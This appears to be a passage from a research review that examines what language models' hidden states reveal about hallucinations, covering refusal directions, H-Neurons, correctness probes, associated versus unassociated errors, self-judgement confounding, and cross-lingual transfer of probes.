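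Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example of ordinary processing applied to poor input in *From Noise to Narrative*. As they scrambled text or images more thoroughly, more features became active in the middle layers of the models they tested, including features unrelated to the input. In another experiment, they used the features active on a document to predict how much a small Gemma model would hallucinate when summarizing it, defining hallucination as the summary's departure from the document. This suggests that some errors have recognizable causes before the model writes anything, but those errors need not come from a special mechanism.

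### Models that answer by default

Other models may not refuse by default. In Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. All the refused questions were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions about such events mentioned a year. The year could therefore have triggered the refusals, regardless of what the model knew about the subject.

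Kazei tested the two explanations by comparing probes trained on the hidden state just before the answer with classifiers that had only the question's text and basic facts about it, such as its topic. A probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at distinguishing upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. For predicting correct answers, the advantage was at most about 3 points, which was within the variation between test runs. In this model, the hidden state contains more information about upcoming refusals than about whether an answer will be right. The signal of correctness was much stronger in Llama 3.2 3B.

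Kazei then pushed Qwen's hidden states along the refusal direction, using 30 questions from each group:

- With a push towards refusal, 97% of the answers that had been wrong began with typical refusal wording, such as "As of", but only 30% became actual refusals. In most of the others, the model went on to give an answer.
- With a strong push away from refusal, 77% of the refusals became wrong answers, while 93% of the correct answers stayed correct.

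Forcing the model to start with the refusal wording, without changing any hidden state, also made it actually refuse about a third of the time. The direction therefore seems to control how the response begins rather than which facts the model can recall.

Kazei also searched 32,768 features for one that marks false answers as a group, and found none. The features that were more active before wrong answers concerned the topic or the wording of the question. Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default, and that a false answer results from the same process when the fact is missing. But the features captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so a marker could exist in the rest.

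If this is right, Haiku gives a false answer when something wrongly suppresses its default refusal, while Qwen gives one when nothing stops it from trying to answer, as it does by default. Neither account requires a separate process for generating falsehoods. The difference may come from later training, where some companies teach refusal more thoroughly than others.

### Recognizing a subject without having the facts

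Recognition and accuracy can also develop separately. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each group.

Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity was among a model's neurons before the model produced any answer. This measure alone separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 for every model and every type of subject. It separated famous names from obscure but real ones just as well, so it does not merely detect odd-looking names.

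The smallest model had this signal and recognized the athletes almost perfectly, but it usually got the facts about them wrong. An athlete counted as correct only if all five sampled answers passed a strict grader, which sometimes penalized answers for being cut off. Of the 42 famous athletes, the smallest model got none correct, and the larger models got 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient standard, the counts for the four models were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

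Separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in one test of the largest model, but results varied with the model and the definition of a right answer. Brzezinka treats that figure as suggestive. Semantic entropy, calculated from five sampled answers, was worse at identifying invented athletes but reached an AUROC as high as 0.87 at identifying wrong answers.

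A signal of recognition can look like a signal of correctness when a test mixes familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Take 200 questions with these results:

| Subject | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 | 95 |

A probe that detects familiarity perfectly, but nothing else, would rank right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88. Among the 100 familiar subjects alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it gives them all the same score. It would miss all 20 errors about familiar subjects and wrongly flag the five lucky guesses about unfamiliar ones.

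The Polish models also made almost no use of the signal. A probe could have flagged nearly all of the invented athletes, but of the models' 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who do not exist, only two were refusals and one was hedged.

### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, compared a model's right and wrong answers. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. Checks for agreement between runs cannot catch these consistent errors.

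For the words that stated each answer, they measured every neuron's contribution to the output of its layer's feed-forward part:

$$\text{contribution of neuron } j = \frac{\|h^{(j)}\|}{\|h\|}$$

Here $h$ is the feed-forward output, $h^{(j)}$ is neuron $j$'s contribution to it, and the bars denote the length of a vector. They then trained a sparse probe, which gives most neurons a weight of zero, to identify false answers. The neurons that raise the probe's score for "false" are called H-Neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons. These made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of the six models.

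The table shows how often the probe classified new answers correctly, with the result for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81% (61%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
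| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The H-Neurons did better than randomly chosen neurons in every test but one, where Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than chance. Random neurons also did better than chance in most tests, so part of the signal extends beyond the H-Neurons.

These results contradict the claim that this group of errors leaves no internal trace, but it is less clear what the trace represents. The questions a model always gets wrong probably concern more obscure subjects than the ones it always gets right, and the experiment did not match the two groups for familiarity. As in the example with 200 questions, some of the probe's success could come from detecting unfamiliar subjects.

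Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, rely on misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions, though the increase was not steady in every model. One model with amplified H-Neurons, for example, described the feathers of cats. Gao and colleagues call these behaviours over-compliance and suggest that guessing is one form of it, since a guess satisfies a request that the model cannot properly fulfil.

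That makes the H-Neurons look more like a control on how readily a model answers than a record of which facts are wrong. The probes also detected errors in the base models, so the signal they detect was present before chat training.

### Retests of the H-Neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and the neurons were again predictive. The probes for Gemma 3 4B used between four and nine of 348,160 neurons and had AUROCs of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on a set of real web searches.

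Switching off the selected neurons caused a small but statistically significant fall in accuracy, from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia with Gemma 3 4B and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions with the medical model. Switching off random neurons in the same layers did not reproduce this effect. Although the selected neurons are associated with false answers, switching them off could lower accuracy by making the model less willing to answer, because the grading counted refusals as wrong. The fall could also reflect general damage to the model, which Cavus and colleagues did not test for.

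The H-Neurons are better understood as a sample from a larger group of neurons that carry similar information than as the only neurons that encode hallucination. If two neurons always rise and fall together, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small accidents in the training data can determine which one it keeps. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B across the three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the probe had left out. Retraining the probe on resampled data also selected partly different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

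Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six kinds of task. Probes averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the kind of task they were trained on, but only 0.56 on the others. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, with the trivia probe reaching 0.87 on biomedical questions. The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference, because Vaddi and Vaddi included making moral judgements, classifying the sentiment of financial news and detecting flaws in code. Mistakes on these tasks are often wrong classifications rather than invented facts, so their results are weaker evidence about whether factual errors share a signal.

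Vaddi and Vaddi also found that switching off the neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the neurons are markers of errors but do not control them. This does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance, not factual accuracy, when they changed the neurons.

Neither retest found neurons that matter only for wrong answers. Finding them would have counted against the same-pathway reading. But overall accuracy shows only the net change. A fall of 2.4 points on 500 questions means 12 fewer right answers, which could come from 12 right answers turning wrong, or from 40 turning wrong while 28 wrong ones turned right. To test the reading properly, researchers would have to report how many answers changed in each direction and compare questions about equally familiar subjects.

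## Wrong answers that use the same recall process as right ones

Models make many of their mistakes about obscure subjects, but they also get facts wrong about well-known people. In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model completing the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The right answer is Honolulu. "Chicago" is wrong, but Obama lived and worked there for years, so "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text. "Tokyo" is also wrong and has no such connection. They call "Chicago" an associated hallucination and "Tokyo" an unassociated one, and argue that a model recalls "Chicago" the same way it recalls "Honolulu".

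If they are right, errors like "Chicago" are the hardest to detect from inside the model, because a familiarity signal would be as strong for these errors as for correct answers.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

The Obama sentence is only an illustration. In the experiment, Cheang and colleagues tested two small models without chat training, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using greedy decoding. They asked the models for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. A typical prompt was "The name of the father of Joe Biden is".

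To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with attention to the subject's name blocked. In the second run the model has to continue the sentence without information about whom it concerns. They then measured how much the probabilities for the next token had changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the normal run, $q_i$ its probability in the blocked run, and $m_i$ the average of the two, then

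$$JS = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two runs give the same probabilities and 0.69 if they have no tokens in common.

Suppose the only options are Chicago, Honolulu and Tokyo. A model assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the normal run, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 when it has no access to Obama's name. The divergence is 0.22, so the answer "Chicago" depends heavily on the name. For a little-known person, the same model might assign 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the normal run, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 without access to the name. The divergence is only 0.008, and the model would have output "Tokyo" for almost anybody.

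Cheang and colleagues counted a wrong answer as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated if it was below.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes and were more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by visits to each person's Wikipedia page. Associated errors rose from 1% of answers about the least popular group to 14% of answers about the most popular. Unassociated errors made up 94% of answers about the least popular group. A warning system based on the subject's fame would therefore miss most associated errors.

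### Comparing the pathways

Cheang and colleagues next disrupted three parts of the computation, one for each step of factual recall that Geva and colleagues found. They corrupted the subject's hidden states in the early layers, blocked attention from the last token to the subject in the middle layers, and corrupted the last token's hidden states in the later layers. All three changes had large effects on correct answers and associated errors, and smaller effects on unassociated errors.

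The subject's hidden-state vectors also differed in length. For associated errors, they were 0.99 times as long as for correct answers. For unassociated errors, the ratio was about 0.96 at the first layer and fell further towards the middle of the network. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the feed-forward weights in the early layers, which they say align better with subjects seen often in training and so produce larger outputs for them.

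At the last token of the prompt, the model has to combine the subject with the question. Cheang and colleagues compared the hidden states of different prompts at this position using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the early layers, the similarity was about 0.9 for every group because little information about the subject had reached this position. By layer 25, it had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. When the model adds little information about the subject, the hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the question, which many prompts share.

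These results support the view that associated errors use the same pathway as correct answers, at least at the level of layers and token positions. The experiments did not compare individual attention heads or neurons, so "Chicago" and "Honolulu" could still depend on different heads or neurons within the same layers. For unassociated errors, the later layers receive less information from the subject, so the same components contribute in different proportions.

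### Detecting the errors and training models to refuse

Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. Each test used 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors for training, and 200 more of each for evaluation. They also tried using the answer's probability and the subject's popularity, neither of which requires access to hidden states. The table shows the AUROC for LLaMA.

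| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe reached 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

An average over all errors would hide this gap. Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors, so if a score had an AUROC of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest, its overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or 0.89. The score would look like a good detector even though it often fails on the mistakes about famous people. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately.

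They found a similar gap when they trained LLaMA to refuse. For one version of the model, they paired 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals and kept the original answers to 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly. For the other, they used associated errors instead. They then tested each version on new questions.

| Trained to refuse | Refused unassociated errors | Refused associated errors |
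|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% |

The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It therefore refused associated errors no more often than right answers, so the training did not help it distinguish the two. If these rates held for all 12,293 prompts, associated errors would rise from 16% of all wrong answers to 43% of those the model still gave.

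Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the hidden states. Unassociated errors have similar hidden states, so a model can learn one pattern and refuse new cases that fit it. The hidden states of associated errors vary with the person each error concerns. But the training was light, with a single pass over 2,000 examples that updated only a small set of added weights. More examples or longer training might improve the results for both kinds of error.

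### How much the sorting explains

In Cheang and colleagues' experiments, the last-token probe distinguished associated errors from facts with an AUROC of 0.69, which is well above chance and varied by only about 0.03 between random selections of the data. The probability of the answer was no better than chance, at 0.49. The hidden state therefore contained information about these errors that was missing from the output score, as it did for some of the image classifiers tested by Perez-Lebel and colleagues. These results contradict Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that associated errors leave "no internal cues to distinguish them" from facts.

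The revised version, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), makes a more moderate claim. According to its subtitle, internal states "mainly" reflect the recall of knowledge. Its abstract describes the hidden states of associated errors and facts as largely overlapping, while the earlier version called them indistinguishable.

The sorting method also affects the results. Dependence on the subject varies by degree, so two errors on either side of the cut-off can be nearly identical. Since the cut-off is the average for correct answers, some correct answers must fall below it too. Cheang and colleagues label errors below the cut-off "unassociated", but they keep all correct answers in one group. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers with the same divergence.

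Part of the pathway result follows directly from the selection, because Cheang and colleagues picked unassociated errors on the basis that blocking attention to the subject had little effect on them. The near-chance result for answer probability may have a similar cause. Blocking the subject can completely change a distribution concentrated on one name, but it often has little effect on one spread thinly over many names. Choosing errors with a large change therefore tends to select confident errors, which are hard to tell from confident correct answers by their probability.

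The length of the subject's hidden states is better evidence, because the model computes them before any information reaches the last token. The link with popularity doesn't follow from the sorting either.

An answer can also depend on the name without the model recalling facts about the person. For example, a Polish surname makes a Polish first name more likely for the father. Blocking the name removes this clue, so a guess based on it could count as an associated error. However, the least popular people have surnames too, and only 1% of LLaMA's answers about them were associated errors, so such guesses are unlikely to explain most associated errors.

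All the prompts were short sentences about family members or birth dates, and both models had about eight billion weights or fewer, so the experiment can't show how common associated errors are in long answers, in larger models or in models that reason before they answer. The last-token probe also used only the final layer, before the model had written its answer, although earlier research had found a stronger signal elsewhere.

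### What a correctness probe picks up

Cheang and colleagues were responding to more optimistic studies. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) reported that the hidden states of models in the LLaMA family differ between genuine and fabricated answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024) asked where in a response this difference is largest. They let four versions of Mistral and Llama 3 answer freely and trained probes on every layer at many token positions.

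The position made a large difference. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", "Hartford" is the word that makes the answer right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens and used a language model to find them. The table shows the AUROC for the chat version of Mistral 7B on trivia questions, on sentences that test whether the model links pronouns to people by gender stereotype, and on mathematics.

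| Signal | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logit of the response | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe at the end of the question works fairly well, before the model has answered. Orgad and colleagues interpret this early signal as information about whether the model can answer the question. The signal weakens as the response begins and is strongest at the exact answer.

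But a probe trained on one kind of task did not work well on tasks that need different skills. A probe for trivia errors might transfer to other factual questions, but when the task was judging the sentiment of a film review, for example, it was no better than a score based on the logits. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Another possibility is that each probe relies on whatever correlates with correct answers in its training data. For trivia, that could be how familiar the subject is, which would be useless for judging a film review.

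Orgad and colleagues also found that probes can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, and that a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though the probe scores a right one higher. Familiarity with the subject cannot explain these results, because the subject is the same for both answers. But the model might treat the two answers differently for some reason other than their truth.

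### When the model's judgement and the facts disagree

One possibility is that a probe for correctness detects whether the model endorses its answer, since models usually endorse right answers and reject wrong ones when asked to check them. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from endorsement by finding answers where the two differ.

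Lu sampled eight answers to each question from the model at a temperature of 1 and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. For each question, Lu picked one right and one wrong answer at random and saved the hidden state at the final token of each. Lu separately showed the same model the question and each answer and asked, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if, for each answer, the model gave either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 0.7.

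This gives four groups. Suppose 1,000 answers fall into them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 550 | 50 |
| Wrong answer | 150 | 250 |

A probe that detected endorsement perfectly, and nothing else, would rank right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77. That is typical for a confidence score, and nobody could tell from the overall AUROC alone that the probe does not measure correctness. The problem would be visible among the 50 right answers that the model rejects and the 150 wrong ones that it endorses, because the probe would rank every wrong answer in this group above every right one, giving an AUROC of 0 for correctness.

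Lu first built an ordinary correctness probe by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right ones, without using any information about the model's judgements. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion weights, Lu fitted the probe on mathematics problems and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that order.

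Lu then tried to isolate the two signals. Let $\mu$ be the average hidden state of a group, with $R$ or $W$ for right or wrong and $+$ or $-$ for endorsed or rejected. The direction for self-judgement compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed:

$$d_{\text{judgement}} = \frac{(\mu_{R+} - \mu_{R-}) + (\mu_{W+} - \mu_{W-})}{2}$$

The direction for correctness compares right with wrong answers while holding the judgement fixed:

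$$d_{\text{correctness}} = \frac{(\mu_{R+} - \mu_{W+}) + (\mu_{R-} - \mu_{W-})}{2}$$

An answer's score is the sum of the numbers in its hidden state, weighted by one of these directions. The next table shows how well each direction predicted its own label in the other subject area, using only answers where judgement and correctness disagreed.

| Model | Judgement, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Judgement, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
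|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

In every case, the judgement direction worked and the correctness direction did worse than guessing. The two labels are exact opposites among these answers, so an AUROC of 0.30 for correctness is the same as 0.70 for self-judgement. The direction meant to isolate correctness must therefore still have contained some self-judgement, possibly because a yes-or-no label is too coarse. If the model endorses right answers more strongly than wrong ones, comparing right with wrong answers inside the endorsed group still compares strong endorsement with weak endorsement.

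The pattern remained when Lu adjusted for the length of the answer and the probability the model had given it. It also appeared when Lu applied the same directions to two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, without fitting anything on those tests. In all 16 combinations, the AUROC was above 0.5 for self-judgement and below 0.5 for correctness.

In the one exception, Lu fitted the directions on some mathematics problems and tested them on others, using Llama-3.1-8B. Both directions worked better than chance, and the correctness direction did slightly better than the judgement direction. A linear signal of correctness beyond the model's own judgement can therefore exist, but here it did not carry over to questions about films.

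Lu's sample deliberately includes only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and only answers on which it later gives a firm verdict. The results therefore don't show how often a probe would be misled in ordinary use. They also don't rule out that a more complicated probe, or one trained for a single subject, could detect correctness where the model's judgement fails.

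It is also unclear what the judgement reflects. A "yes" could come from checking the answer, from the answer's fluency, from the familiarity of the names in it, or from a tendency to agree with what the model has already written. If it comes from familiarity, Lu's result and that of Cheang and colleagues may reflect the same signal. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago would be likely to produce "Chicago" and then judge it correct.

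### Transfer between languages

A probe that works in several languages can't be relying on particular words. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested this with Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that many people in India use in messages. Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered questions about short passages in Hindi, English or Hinglish. Probes trained only on Hindi or only on English identified wrong answers in Hinglish with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99.

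These figures are probably too high as a measure of transfer. Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some words in the Hindi ones with English translations, so the Hindi probes were tested on versions of questions they had trained on. This may be why the Hindi probes often did better on Hinglish than probes trained on Hinglish, which Singh tested only on new questions.

Right answers were also scarce in Hindi and Hinglish. Mistral answered fewer than 1% of those questions correctly, or about 20 in each language, compared with 61% in English. A program graded the answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, so a correct reply in English to a Hindi question could be marked wrong. The probe might then partly detect the language of the reply. The task also tests reading more than memory, because the answers were in the supplied passage.

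*MultiHaluDet* (2026) covered more varied languages. It translated English questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic and kept the original right/wrong labels. Singh describes the transfer from English as strong. But because the answers were translations, the test shows how a model processes a false answer in another language, not whether the model's own mistakes in that language produce the same signal. The samples were also small, with 100 examples per language from each of two collections.

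The results are more mixed when models write their own answers in both languages. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) gave six models the English questions of TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions, and an Arabic translation of the same questions. The detector used changes in the hidden states from layer to layer, along with attention patterns and token probabilities. The table compares how well detectors trained on Arabic and on English find errors in Arabic.

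| Model | Trained on Arabic | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 |

For Phi-4-mini, training the detector on English did not worsen its results. For Silma, a model adapted for Arabic, the detector went from one of the best results to worse than guessing. Alansari and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a model's internal representations of the two languages overlap. Silma's errors had a clear pattern in Arabic, but a different one in English.

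Even perfect transfer between languages would not show that a probe detects truth, because it could be detecting familiarity or the model's own judgement of the answer. Both should transfer too, since famous people are famous in Arabic as well as in English, and a model that rates an answer as correct in one language will often rate its translation the same way. A test between languages can separate these from correctness only if it includes cases where they don't match it.

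### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Cheang and colleagues sort errors by what happens inside the model, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* sorts them by how the model responds when the question's wording, the instructions and the decoding settings are varied. An error is a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly in at least one version, and a confabulation if it never answers correctly or expresses doubt. The paper puts errors where the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt in at least one version in a third group, which it does not count as hallucinations.

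The paper applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. With ten versions of each question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% involved expressed doubt. So in most cases the model could produce the right answer but had not done so. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed doubt rose to 32%. Many apparent confabulations became admissions of ignorance once the prompt allowed them, although a single expression of doubt was enough to move an error out of the confabulation group.

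The labels depend on how many wordings of each question the researchers try. A question can move from confabulation to semantic illusion when a new wording succeeds, but it can never move back. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on how often the model lacks usable knowledge. The labels became fairly stable after about ten wordings.

The distinction affects both correction and detection. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of semantic illusions but only 4% of confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside information corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. The best uncertainty signals for detecting confabulations came from inside the model, and they detected confabulations more reliably than semantic illusions. Methods that relied on expressions of doubt in the text were the worst at detecting confabulations, because confabulations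 contain no such expressions.

This fits the finding that probes are good at detecting unassociated errors, where the model has little knowledge of the subject. But the two ways of sorting errors need not agree. A model might have learned that Obama is connected with Chicago without learning where he was born. It would then answer "Chicago" however the question was worded, which makes the error a confabulation. The error would also be an associated one, because the answer would still depend on Obama's name. Applying both tests to the same errors would show how often this happens.
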